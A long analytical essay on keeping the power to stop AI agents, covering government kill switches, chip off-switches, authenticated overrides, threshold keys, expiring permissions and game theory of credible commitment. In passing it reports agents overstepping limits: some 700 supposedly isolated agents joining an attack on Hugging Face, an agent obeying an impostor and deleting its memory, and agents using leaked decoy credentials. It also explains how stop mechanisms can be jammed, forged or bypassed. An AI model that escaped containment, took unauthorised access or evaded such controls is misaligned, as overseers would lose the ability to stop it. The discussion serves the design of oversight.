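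The customer does better still by keeping the weaker model as a spare. It then loses only 10 a day during the outage, or 190 in all, plus the cost of keeping the spare ready. If an interruption did serious damage beyond the lost work, the spare would be worth even more. Most customers who fear a foreign switch are therefore likely to add a second supplier or a fallback model before they abandon the first supplier. Either choice would fit the French council's call for reduced dependence.

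The June order also shows that Washington can already interrupt a hosted service without a kill switch law, so customers who fear that power have a reason to hedge whether or not the bill passes. Lieu argued in August that the order supported his case because the government had used a trade instrument that offered nothing between inaction and a shutdown felt around the world. Defined thresholds and milder options could reassure some buyers. But the bill would add a shutdown power while leaving the export-control power in place, so foreign customers would be subject to both.

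### Kill switches in chips

A remote switch in a chip would worry buyers more than one in a hosted service, because they expect to control the hardware they own. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, which it had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied in August with a public promise of "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that such switches would help hackers. He distinguished them from the remote-wipe feature on a phone, which the user chooses and controls.

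Nvidia's promise is the clearest case of a seller ruling out a switch to satisfy customers, but it applies only to switches controlled by someone other than the chips' owner. The owner of a data centre full of Nvidia chips can still turn them off, and Reber did not object to software that lets owners do so remotely.

Chinese authorities also urged companies that month to avoid the H20, which they said might have a hidden switch. They went further than the Europeans had after the June withdrawal. The security complaint may have been sincere, but Beijing also had a commercial motive, because every chip that Chinese companies did not buy from Nvidia was a possible sale for a domestic manufacturer.

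Americans disagreed over whether a bill in Congress would create the kind of switch that Nvidia had ruled out. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that advanced chips stay in authorised locations, so that smugglers cannot divert them. O'Grady writes that it mandates a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says the text explicitly forbids one. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also finds that the draft avoids language suggesting mandatory kill switches and bars features that could disable a chip without due process. O'Grady appears to be wrong about the bill's wording.

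Sellers may lose business anyway. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) warns that untested mechanisms on chips could undermine global trust in American products. A foreign buyer can't easily check whether a chip that can report its location can also be shut down remotely. In August 2025 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) discussed the bill alongside the backdoor allegations and suggested that American chips might already contain ways to lock or monitor them.

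### Programs that nobody can stop

A few developers have gone further than Nvidia and offered programs that even they cannot stop. Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, runs on smart contracts. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change them. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned the service, saying that North Korean hackers and other criminals had laundered money through it. The main website went offline, but the contracts kept running because nobody had a key that the government could demand.

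In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not use the sanctions law against the unchangeable contracts. The judges reasoned that the law applies to property, and that nobody can own something nobody can control or keep others from using. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. If the developers had kept a pause key, the contracts might have counted as property, and officials could have pressured the key's holders to use it.

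The lock protected the software better than it protected its developers. In August 2025 a jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. A company that sells agents to banks or hospitals cannot count on the same defence, because its customers want a supplier that takes responsibility for mistakes.

Tornado Cash follows fixed rules and involves no AI. In a closer precedent, in October 2024, the AI company Nous Research and a team from Flashbots, a blockchain research company, gave an AI agent sole control of a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. The agent's passwords existed only inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. The developers could not log in and post in the agent's place until the program released the passwords after seven days.

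The enclave kept people from taking over the agent, but whoever ran the computer could still have switched it off. Most agents that use a blockchain have similar weak points, because a large language model is far too expensive to run on the blockchain. The contract that holds the agent's money may be beyond anyone's control, but the model that controls its spending runs on an ordinary server. An agent also has to pay for its computing, so it stops when its wallet is empty unless it can earn more or somebody adds money.

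Some buyers want programs that nobody can stop, mainly to move money without interference or to prove that no human is behind an agent. They have little in common with the ministries and companies that complained in June 2026. A ministry that wants protection from Washington needs its own switch, and an agent that nobody can stop would not give it one.

### Developers that made stopping faster

OpenAI has moved towards stronger recall. It competes directly with Anthropic and Google for the same customers, so it should be among the first to give up recall if competition were pushing the leading developers to do so. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Earlier that autumn, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited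 access to the internet.

The Hugging Face breach gave the company a strong reason to build such a system, but it also shows that a 35-second switch saves little time if it takes days to discover that there is something to stop. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another managed to communicate, and some 700 of them took part in the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

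OpenAI's system is evidence against the idea that competition makes developers give up control of their agents. But the switch is the developer's own, so customers don't have to trust it and foreign governments don't have to fear it. The system therefore can't show whether customers would avoid a switch that a government controls.

In September 2026 a British parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI law. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, but he indicated that international principles should come before a British bill. If many countries adopted similar duties, customers who wanted to avoid government switches would have fewer alternatives, though they might still prefer a switch controlled by the British or French government to one controlled by the American government.

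Existing laws put little pressure on anyone. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contained binding requirements for stopping AI systems. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when a system may resume. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people can interrupt high-risk systems with a stop button or a similar procedure, but rarely specifies who may use it or when.

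His study of AI incidents found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of cases, and it suggests why. Physical and agentic systems mostly lacked the technical capacity for a stop. For informational, economic and societal harms, what was missing was mostly the legal or institutional authority to order one. Both gaps can arise from neglect, without customers demanding unstoppable systems.

The two language models coded the incidents independently, under rules Perez had fixed in advance. Agreement between them would reduce random mistakes, but both could misread a news report in the same way, and reports often leave out how a system stopped. The sample also makes stops look rarer than they are, because a system that somebody stops before it does harm usually never becomes an incident.

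People with both the authority and the capacity to stop a machine may still not do so. In February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and the moving steps pulled his shirt tight around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which any of them could have used. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and McCluskey died ten days later.

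## Can authentication keep the power to stop while removing the weakness?

An AI agent needs a secure override, which lets authorised people stop it and prevents anyone else from doing so. The override needs several parts, each to protect against a different attack.

### A signature and a counter

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents that buy supplies for its customers. To protect its stop commands from forgery, it creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and installs the public key in the program that controls each agent. When a manager tells agent 4172 to stop, a computer uses the private key to calculate a digital signature, a long number that depends on every character of the command. The control program uses the public key to check that the number fits the command. Without the private key, a forger has no practical way to find a number that fits, and a signature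 copied from another command will not fit this one.

The check has to run in ordinary software, outside the language model. Ash, the agent that shut down for an impostor, judged the order by a display name and the tone of the messages. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) criticises today's agents for protecting their passwords with controls that someone can persuade the agent to ignore. It proposes keeping an agent's keys in hardware and having a person sign a mandate that limits what the agent may do.

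NVIDIA (2026) has announced a product that moves enforcement further out of the agent's reach. Its Sentry software runs on a separate processor, which sits on the agent's only path to the model and can contain the agent within milliseconds.

The company can publish the whole design as long as it keeps the private key secret. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. People who build or repair a system will eventually leak its design, and a key is quicker to replace than a design. Publication also lets outside experts look for flaws. An opponent who takes an agent apart finds only the public key, which can check a stop order but not create one.

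A signature shows who wrote an order but not when. Suppose the company stops agent 4172 on Monday, repairs it and restarts it. An opponent who recorded Monday's order can send it again on Tuesday, and the signature will still be valid. To prevent this, the company can number its orders and have each agent reject any number that is not higher than the last one it accepted. The control program must then keep that number stored through a restart. A timestamp removes this requirement but needs a clock that an opponent cannot set back. If the link works in both directions, the agent can send a random number, called a nonce, and accept only an order that includes it.

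These checks take a little time, which matters for some machines. *Smart meter security*, a 2011 survey by Anderson and Fuloria, describes a proposed standard for signing the messages that devices in an electrical substation send one another. The messages had to arrive within 4 milliseconds, but ordinary hardware needed tens of milliseconds to create and check a signature. Manufacturers said they could not comply, and the standard's working group began looking at other methods. An agent that orders supplies can easily tolerate a delay of tens of milliseconds.

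### Two keys out of three

With a single private key, an attacker has to steal only one secret or threaten only one person. Under threshold approval, the company gives separate keys to three people, and its agents obey any stop order that two of them have signed. An attacker then needs two keys. The company can still stop its agents if one holder is ill, has lost a key or refuses to sign.

Suppose there are three keys, any two of which can issue a stop, and each has a 5% chance of being stolen, independently of the others. The chance that an attacker gets exactly two keys is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.7125%, and the chance of getting all three is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. The attacker therefore has a 0.725% chance of being able to issue a stop, compared with 5% for a single key.

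The same arithmetic applies to genuine stop orders. If the company can reach each holder with probability 95%, it reaches all three 85.7375% of the time and exactly two 13.5375% of the time. A genuine order then succeeds 99.275% of the time, compared with 95% if there is only one holder.

| Signatures required | Chance that an attacker can issue a stop | Chance that a genuine stop succeeds |
|---|---|---|
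| One, from a single holder | 5% | 95% |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 99.99% |
| Any two of three | 0.725% | 99.275% |
| All three | 0.01% | 85.7% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 99.88% |

Requiring any one of three signatures makes genuine stops more reliable but also makes theft easier, and requiring all three does the opposite. Requiring two of three is better than a single key in both respects, so in the earlier comparison of losses, recall prevents more loss and hostile stops cause less. It is also slower, because a second person has to read the order and decide whether to sign.

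The figures depend heavily on the keys being stolen independently. If all three holders sign on the same model of phone, a flaw in its software may expose every key. Suppose each key still has a 5% chance of theft, but one percentage point of that comes from a flaw that exposes all three at once. The attacker's chance of success rises to about 1.5%, twice the earlier figure. If the whole 5% came from the shared flaw, the attacker's chance would be 5%, and the extra keys would give no protection against theft.

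Torges therefore lists avoiding a single shared vulnerability among the safeguards for automated armies. Shared software can also let an attacker bypass the keys. In ITPro's *Government's smart meter project could be a security risk*, a critic of Britain's smart meters warned that a rogue programmer at a metering company could "insert code that would make every meter turn off on a particular date". Requiring three signatures on every order would not prevent that, because the meters would switch off without an order. The company needs similar controls on software updates, such as requiring two people to approve each one.

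The holders are also not independent if they share a chain of command. If all three report to one chief executive, an opponent who coerces the chief executive may get all three signatures. The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 bound the whole company, so dividing a key among its employees would have made no difference. Holders in separate organisations and countries would be harder to coerce together, but they would also be harder to reach at short notice, and the owner could no longer stop its own agents without outside help.

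### Limiting the damage from a wrongful stop

Threshold approval makes a hostile stop less likely, but if one order can halt all 10,000 agents, an attacker who gets past the approval check can halt them all.

Electricity companies created this problem on a national scale. They wanted smart meters with a remote off switch so they could move customers who did not pay onto prepayment without sending a van. Anderson and Fuloria had raised the issue in a 2010 conference paper, "Who controls the off switch?", and in their survey they warned that a hostile state might use the switches to black out a country without bombing its power stations. Britain planned for one company to control all 52 million of its electricity and gas meters. An attacker might not need the keys that sign commands to the meters, because the systems for software updates, tariffs and billing could offer other ways in.

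Recovery would also be slow. Anderson and Fuloria expected a government to let electricians bypass dead meters, while contractors might spend a year or more visiting every house. The harm from a wrongful stop therefore depends partly on how quickly the owner can reverse it. A paused agent on a server can resume in minutes, but Ash had deleted its memory and instructions.

The company can limit the damage by dividing its agents into 20 groups of 500, each with its own set of keys. An attacker who obtains one group's keys can then stop only 5% of the agents. As with Frankel's divided missile codes, this also makes it slower for the company to stop every agent. If each group requires two signatures, stopping them all takes 40 signatures.

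*Optional Traps* (2026) tested the narrowest version of this idea, in which every agent has its own signed identity. AI agents attacked a gateway baited with decoy credentials. Three agents used a decoy within a minute of receiving it, and the gateway immediately revoked their access. It refused their next 58 requests, while the other agents kept their access. In another run, the gateway also cut off a legitimate agent that had the correct key but used a "leaked" one it found instead. Separate identities can confine each such mistake to a single agent, but they don't prevent it.

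The company can also make its stops less severe. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a suspended agent from a retired one, so that a company can withdraw an agent's authority without deleting the agent and its records. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that officials who order a shutdown ask for the least disruptive measure that will end the incident. The company could let any one key holder pause an agent for an hour but require two signatures to shut it down. A thief with one key could then cause only short interruptions, and a single employee could still act quickly in an emergency.

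A rate limit caps the number of stop orders that can take effect in a given time. Britain's smart-meter network has such limits for signed commands that its rules class as critical. *SECMP0008*, a document from SECCo, the company that administers those rules, explains that energy suppliers and the network operator each set a maximum number for every type of command. If commands exceed a limit, the operator holds them in its central systems before they reach the meters. A supplier can then tell the operator to delete them or send them on.

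Originally, the network applied no limit to a critical command if the supplier failed to set one. The new default is zero, according to Smart DCC's *Anomaly Detection Threshold (ADT) June 2023 Release user guidelines* (2023), so the network holds every such command until the supplier sets a limit. The same release added a counter to the files in which suppliers set their limits. If the last file was number 164, the network rejects any later file numbered below 165, so nobody can restore looser limits by replaying an old file. Suppliers still have to choose sensible limits, because the 999,999 used in the guidelines' sample lines would hold back very little.

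Rate limits also delay genuine stops. Suppose the company's system accepts at most 100 stop orders an hour. If the company discovers a thief after three hours, the thief will have stopped 300 agents instead of 10,000, but recalling every agent in a real emergency would take 100 hours. The company could allow the limit to be lifted only when all three key holders agree, which is safer than requiring two but fails if one of them can't be reached.

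### Orders that arrive but do not stop the work

An agent can accept a genuine order and still leave work running. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) tested this with a worker program that had already scheduled an action. The worker acknowledged the controller's order to cancel, but the action still went through. Withdrawing the authority behind the action did not prevent it either. The action failed only when the controller also blocked it at the point where it would take effect.

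For the company's agents, that point might be the payment system. A stop order that reaches only the agent may leave a queued payment that the bank will process unless someone tells it to refuse. The test ran on one machine with harmless stand-in records, so it does not show how often commercial services fail in this way. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* also proposes that a system report a stop as complete only once it has evidence from every place where work could continue. If any evidence is missing, the system would report the result as indeterminate.

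### When no order arrives

Signatures do not ensure that a stop order arrives. As with a drone, jamming an agent's communications can prevent recall if the agent carries on by default when it loses contact, or force a stop if it stops by default.

The owner can still work out which default does less harm when an agent loses contact. If the agent carries on, the expected loss is the chance that it will need recalling before contact returns, multiplied by the cost of the accident. If it stops, the loss is the cost of the interruption. With the earlier figures of a 0.5% chance, a $200 million accident and a $5 million interruption, carrying on costs $1 million on average, so the agent should carry on. If the accident would cost $2 billion, carrying on costs $10 million on average, so the agent should stop.

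This comparison assumes that contact has been lost, but the default also affects how often that happens. An opponent who wants to interrupt the work has more reason to jam an agent that stops when it loses contact. An agent that has gone silent may also be much more likely than usual to need recalling, because the fault that broke the link may have damaged the agent too.

Owners can choose something between the two defaults.

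| Design | What a jammer has to do | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring permission with a grace period | Block renewals until the permission runs out | During jamming, a recall can take as long as the grace period |
| Retreat to a safe state | Block the link long enough to trigger the retreat | The agent abandons its work |
| Several independent links | Block all of them at once | More equipment and more to maintain |

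An expiring permission lets the agent run for a set period, after which it stops unless someone has renewed the permission. If the company issues permissions that last an hour and renews them every minute, a jammer who blocks the link for ten minutes won't stop the agent. But if the company decides to stop the agent while the link is jammed, it may have to wait almost an hour. Doubling the period roughly doubles both the time a jammer must block the link to stop the agent and the longest the company may have to wait. If the company also uses signed stop orders, it can stop the agent at once whenever the link is working.

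How much harm an agent can do between losing authority and its permission expiring depends on its speed. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) multiplies the number of actions an agent takes per second by the length of its permission. If the permission lasts a minute, someone who makes one request a second can make 60 after losing authority. An agent that makes 100 a second can make 6,000, and one that makes 10,000 a second can make 600,000.

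Parakhin, an engineer at the identity-management company Okta, proposes permissions that expire after a set number of actions rather than a set time. In a simulation of an agent making 100 requests per time step, a permission lasting 60 steps allowed 6,000 requests after revocation, while one limited to 50 requests allowed 50. Even an immediate order to revoke allowed 500, because it took five steps to reach the agent.

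But a tight limit makes jamming easier. An agent that makes 100 requests a second uses up a permission for 50 requests in half a second, so anyone who can delay its renewals for longer than that can halt it. A tight limit suits an agent that could do great harm in a few seconds and can safely wait, such as one that transfers money between accounts.

Moving to a safe state reduces the harm when an agent stops. The European Union's AI Act calls for a halt "in a safe state", but Perez notes that such rules rarely specify what counts as safe. An agent that orders supplies might finish the payment it has begun, start no new ones, and pass its open orders to a person. A drone might fly home, though the flight home may be no safer than its mission. In either case, a jammer who only wanted to interrupt the work would still succeed.

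Several independent links make jamming harder without making the agent stop more readily. If an opponent has a 10% chance of blocking each of three links, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of blocking all three is 0.1%. Links that run through the same cable or cloud company may fail together, just as keys stored on the same phones may leak together. Signatures make extra links safer to add, because a link that accepts unsigned orders would give a forger another way to command the agent.

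### Chips that stop unless someone renews their licence

The most detailed design of this kind, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), is meant to let authorities stop stolen or smuggled AI chips in unknown locations. A chip in a shielded building with no internet connection cannot receive an order to stop, so the design relies on permissions that expire.

Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would control some simple but essential function. When the chip is switched on, every block has an allowance of zero. Each block generates a random 128-bit nonce, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser, such as a regulator. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that nonce. The block checks the signature against a public key built into the circuit and raises its allowance. Every operation reduces the allowance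 by one, and at zero the block stops performing its function.

A licence works only for its own nonce, so nobody can reuse an old one. The chip stores no secret that an opponent could extract. Petrie would also have several independent parties sign each licence and use different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft exposes only part of the stock.

A stolen signing key lets a thief stop agents if the system uses signed stop orders, but in Petrie's design it lets the thief keep chips running. To stop the chips, an attacker has to destroy the keys or block the licences. American bombers that turned back without a "go" order could likewise be stopped by blocking the order. Petrie suggests keeping encrypted backups in several places in case keys are destroyed. In case licences are blocked, he suggests making them last for days, which leaves time to send new ones by satellite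 or carry them in on a storage device.

The number of signatures a licence requires also determines how many authorisers it takes to stop the chips. If two of three must sign, any two can stop the chips by refusing, but one alone cannot. If all three must sign, each has a veto over every chip, but a renewal also fails whenever one of them is out of reach. If each had an independent 5% chance of being out of reach, about 14% of renewals would fail.

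Thousands of blocks on each chip protect against unauthorized use, because an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. But they also create more ways for a working chip to stop by mistake. Petrie notes that if any part of a chip fails, the chip's overall calculation goes wrong. If a chip had 10,000 blocks and each had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly refusing to work, the chip would have about a 1% chance of a fault. Petrie thinks manufacturers can control this risk with the same techniques they use for other circuits.

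The design is still a proposal. Petrie estimates that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of a leading AI chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes the design with technically plausible ideas that have no working prototype. It cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, and another 4 years before enough chips have the feature. The paper also compares Petrie's design with one that puts a single guard processor in a tamper-proof case. One processor is easier to protect physically, but the whole chip depends on it.

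Chip owners may not want either design, because both give someone else the power to stop their hardware. One of Petrie's goals is to keep outsiders from using the blocks to stop legitimate work or steal data, but that does not cover a regulator that withholds a licence. Owners of isolated data centres may also object to sending out about 10 kilobytes of nonces for each renewal, because they cannot easily check that the data contains nothing else.

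### Why secure keys do not help in a confrontation

Authentication removes much of the security reason for giving up the ability to recall agents, but jammers, disloyal programmers and governments that can give orders to every key holder remain threats.

The expense of security could lead some owners to drop an emergency function. Anderson and Fuloria describe American rules that imposed heavy fines on power companies for failing to identify and report how they protected critical equipment. A power station that could start up without the grid counted as critical, because engineers need such stations to restore power after a blackout. Owners of coal-fired stations removed the diesel generators that made this possible, which took the stations outside the rules and made the grid more fragile. Strict security rules for stop switches could similarly lead owners to drop the switches if they were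 free to do so. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to have one.

Authentication does not remove the bargaining reason for building agents that cannot be recalled, and a more reliable recall channel can weaken the owner's position. Suppose North's vessel in the strait obeys a recall order with probability r, and North always sends the order if South holds its course. South then gets 5 if the recall works and −10 if it fails, for an average of 15r − 10. It gets 1 if it yields, so it does better by holding its course whenever r is above 11/15, or about 73%. If North improves its recall channel from 70% to 99% reliability and South knows it, South stops yielding, and North's expected payoff falls from 5 to 0.89.

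## Can a side commit itself credibly and still keep an override?

The recall channel that weakens North's threat in the strait would also let North stop a vessel that has lost its bearings and is heading for a ferry. Ideally, North would give up the power to concede and keep the power to correct a fault. But North would send the same order in both cases, so for the threat to be credible, South has to believe that North will send it only when something has gone wrong.

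### An exception for malfunctions

Suppose the vessel has a 2% chance of malfunctioning on a crossing, and North loses 50 points if it malfunctions and nobody can stop it. A full lock then lowers North's expected score by 1 point. If South yields, North expects 4 points instead of 5, which is still better than the 3 it would get by sharing the strait. If the loss from a malfunction were more than 100 points, North would do better to share.

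With a lock that exempts malfunctions, North loses nothing if the override always works, and 0.1 points if it fails one time in ten. The exemption barely weakens the threat, as long as North uses the override only for real faults. If South holds its course, there is a 2% chance that the vessel malfunctions and North recalls it, which gives South 5, and a 98% chance of a collision, which gives South −10. South's average is −9.7, far below the 1 it gets by yielding.

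But North has the same reason to misuse the exception as to bluff about a lock. South therefore expects North to invent a malfunction at the last moment, and holds its course. If North alone decides what counts as a malfunction, the lock gives it no bargaining power.

However, the exception can work even if some false claims succeed, because with these payoffs South should hold its course only if it expects a recall in more than about 73% of confrontations. A milder collision leaves less room for abuse. If a collision gave South −1 instead of −10, that threshold would fall to one in three.

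Before the vessel sails, North's engineers could program it to accept a recall only if its sensors showed a fault, such as a flooded compartment or a large navigation error. South would then have to trust the sensors and the code that reads them, which is almost as hard as trusting a full lock. South could also open the override itself by sending false satellite-navigation signals to create a navigation error, much as protesters stopped driverless cars with traffic cones. And engineers can list only the faults they foresee. If the vessel chased the wrong target while its sensors showed none of those faults, it would refuse a recall.

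An exception can also be useless when its owner needs it. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could approve, the AI could never use the exception, even for a change its developers would have wanted.

### Making it expensive to back down

North could instead keep full control of its vessel and arrange to suffer if it backs down. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can make a threat credible. They can tie their hands by exposing themselves to later consequences if they don't follow through, such as the anger of voters who heard the threat. They can also sink costs by paying in advance, for example to mobilise troops.

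To commit itself credibly in the strait, North needs a penalty of more than 11 points for recalling its vessel. With a penalty of 12, North gets −11 if it recalls the vessel and −10 if it collides, so it would rather collide, and South should yield. North can still recall the vessel in an emergency. If a malfunction would lose it 50 points, North would accept the 12-point penalty and stop the vessel. At a 2% chance of malfunction, the average loss is 0.24 points, compared with 1 point if North could not recall the vessel.

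North could do better still if a court refunded the penalty when the fault was genuine. Investigators could take months to examine the wreck or the logs, whereas under a rule that controls the override itself, someone has to tell real faults from excuses within minutes.

The penalty has to grow with the damage a collision would do. If a collision gave North −100, the penalty would have to exceed 101, and an owner may have nothing that large to pledge. Penalties also don't help when both sides have made the same pledge. Each navy then prefers a collision to paying the penalty, although both would cancel the pledges if they could.

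Sinking costs, by contrast, can only show what kind of navy North is, because money already spent doesn't change what North prefers once South refuses to yield. Suppose some navies are so determined that giving way would be worse for them than a collision, and South yields only to navies that have first spent a certain sum. An ordinary navy that imitated a determined one would get 5 instead of 1, so it wouldn't do so if the sum were more than 4. A determined navy would still spend the sum, because South's yielding saves it from a collision. It needs no lock and can keep its override without weakening the threat.

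In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objects that mobilising an army sends both kinds at once, because it costs money whatever happens and also improves the chance of winning a war. With both effects in the model, leaders can bluff. The second effect matters in the strait too. If escort ships raised North's payoff from a clash from −10 to −4, a penalty just above 5 would be enough to tie its hands.

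### Lending out the override

Schelling objected to relying on a third person because an opponent can bargain with that person instead. North can reduce that risk by giving the third person a narrow mandate. A neutral engineering institute might hold the recall key, with authority to use it only on evidence of a fault. It could not trade the key for a concession from South, and requiring two of three institutes to approve a recall would make bribery harder.

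Neither of the two mistakes the institute can make has to be rare. If it refuses one genuine fault in ten, North loses 0.1 points on average. If it accepts half of North's false claims, South should still yield, since that is well below the 73% threshold.

The institute's refusals are harder to make believable. If two vessels are a minute apart and an engineer suspects that North is lying, the engineer must either break the mandate or allow a collision. South may reasonably expect a decent person to break it, especially if the vessels carry fuel or sail near a port. The arrangement is more convincing when a clash would destroy only money and machines. The contest must also be slow enough for someone to examine the evidence, which rules out most trading software.

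North could also lock the vessel only during the contest. If the 2% chance of malfunction is spread evenly over a ten-day voyage and the lock covers only the day in the strait, the expected loss falls from 1 point to 0.1. Nous Research and Flashbots used a timed lock when they sealed their agent's passwords for seven days.

An opponent who can wait will wait for the lock to expire. If South can delay its crossing until North gets its override back, and then expects to win 5 instead of 1, waiting is worthwhile as long as it reduces South's payoff by less than 4. This doesn't matter if North's vessel has already passed through by then, but it matters a great deal in a dispute over an island, which will still be there when the lock expires.

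### Promises that depend on the other side's promise

All these devices help one side against another. If both sides would be better off keeping recall, each could instead make its commitment conditional on the other's. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how software makes this possible. Each player submits a program to choose its action, and each program can read the other's text before choosing.

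The two developers described earlier, for whom backing down would mean bankruptcy, both lock their agents and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both kept recall. Suppose each instead submits a program that keeps recall if the other program's text is identical to its own, and locks otherwise. The texts match, so both keep recall and get 3. A developer that submits any other program faces a locked rival and can get at most 2, so neither gains by changing.

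The same rule works in the strait, where a navy that departs from it gets at most 1. But a pair of programs under which North always locks and South always yields also works, because South can't do better against a locked rival than to yield. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against hostile opponents. The theorem greatly widens the range of possible agreements, but the players still have to settle which one to choose.

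An agreement that depends on exact copies is also fragile, because an extra space in one program would make the texts differ and both sides would lock. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run the opponent's program instead of comparing texts. These programs respond the same way to any two opponents that behave the same way.

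Oesterheld (2018) proposed a simple program of this kind in *Robust program equilibrium*. It cooperates outright with a small probability. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action. The small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. If the probability is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average.

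Whether the programs compare texts or run simulations, each developer has to let its rival's program read or run its own, and prove that this is the program it will use. A language model is unsuited to this because nobody can reliably read its intentions from its billions of numerical weights. The rule about recall would therefore have to be in the ordinary software that controls the agent.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) describes conditional commitments that don't require reading code. In one example, two divorcing spouses each hire a lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, while a tough lawyer is always aggressive. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, they settle, and neither would gain by switching to a tough one. The lawyers only have to know each other's type. Developers could imitate this if an outside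 body certified which agents can still be recalled when dealing with other certified agents.

Kalai and colleagues also show how conditions fail when they are badly worded. Suppose two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, because each price would have to be lower than the other. If two governments each promise to do whatever the other does about recall, they would keep their promises whether both kept recall or both locked, so the promises don't determine which happens.

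Kalai and colleagues avoid such problems by making each side's commitment depend on the other side's commitment itself, such as the text of an advertisement, rather than on the resulting action. They prove that such voluntary commitments can support every outcome of a two-person game that gives each side at least what it could guarantee itself, including outcomes in which a joint lottery decides who gives way. They caution that their commitment devices are mathematical constructs and may not be "natural" in real life.

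### Softening the collision without inviting it

Rivals may fail to agree on any outcome because each expects to win without an agreement. A safe Pareto improvement, a kind of change that the Center on Long-Term Risk is studying, makes every possible result at least as good for both sides as the one it replaces, so both can accept it without admitting that they might have lost.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates the idea with two countries that want the same desert. Each lets a commission decide whether to send an army to claim it. If both send armies, they fight, and each gets −3. If only one does, that country gets 2 and the other 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

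The two parliaments could tell their commissions to send no armies and to treat a clash between two unarmed claims as if it were worth −3. The commissions would then face the same choices with the same payoffs, so they should decide as before. But where they would have gone to war, two unarmed delegations would make rival claims instead, and each country would get 1.

The strait has a similar solution. Suppose the navies install a joint override that stops both vessels just before a collision, so that each gets 0 instead of −10. Neither navy can use it to yield alone, so it leaves the threats in place. If each navy still locks about 15% of the time, as in the earlier equilibrium, the override prevents a collision in 2.4% of crossings and raises each navy's average payoff from 2.69 to 2.93.

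But the commanders must behave as if the override did not exist, or the milder outcome will tempt them to lock more often. Each would then lock two-thirds of the time, and the average payoff would fall to 1.67, worse than with no override. Human commanders would find it hard to keep fearing a collision that they know won't happen. An AI agent might behave this way more reliably if its owner could build the −10 into its goals and prove this to the other side.

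Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the instructions are public and binding, and that each side's instructions take effect only if the other side gives matching ones. They also assume that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. They don't assume that anyone can predict how the representatives will play.

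In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study promises that others can check afterwards by watching what happens, so neither side needs to look inside the other's decision-making. Courts or a concern for reputation could enforce these promises. In one version, the two sides first promise which real actions they will take for each combination of written moves. They then write their moves on paper and reveal them together.

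*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments between the players. In its example, two drivers get 3 each if both swerve and −9 each if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The second driver can also concede completely, but by default never does, because conceding gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing.

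Now the drivers play on paper. If the first holds course on paper and the second swerves, the second concedes completely in reality and the first gives it 3 of the 8. They end up with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both hold course on paper, a lottery decides between a real crash and both swerving, with an average payoff of −2 each. The lottery still produces a crash about 42% of the time, which keeps the paper contest as intimidating, in proportion, as the original.

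In tests on randomly generated games, payments made such improvements possible much more often. But the scheme works only if each side can act on the result, and an owner who cannot reach a vessel cannot tell it that it has lost on paper.

| Approach | What each side has to check about the other |
|---|---|
| Matching programs | The full text of the program, and that it is the one in use |
| Simulating programs | A working copy of the program |
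| Conditional commitment devices | Which device the other side chose |
| Public instructions to representatives | The instructions, and that they bind |
| Contest on paper | Whether its later actions match the result |

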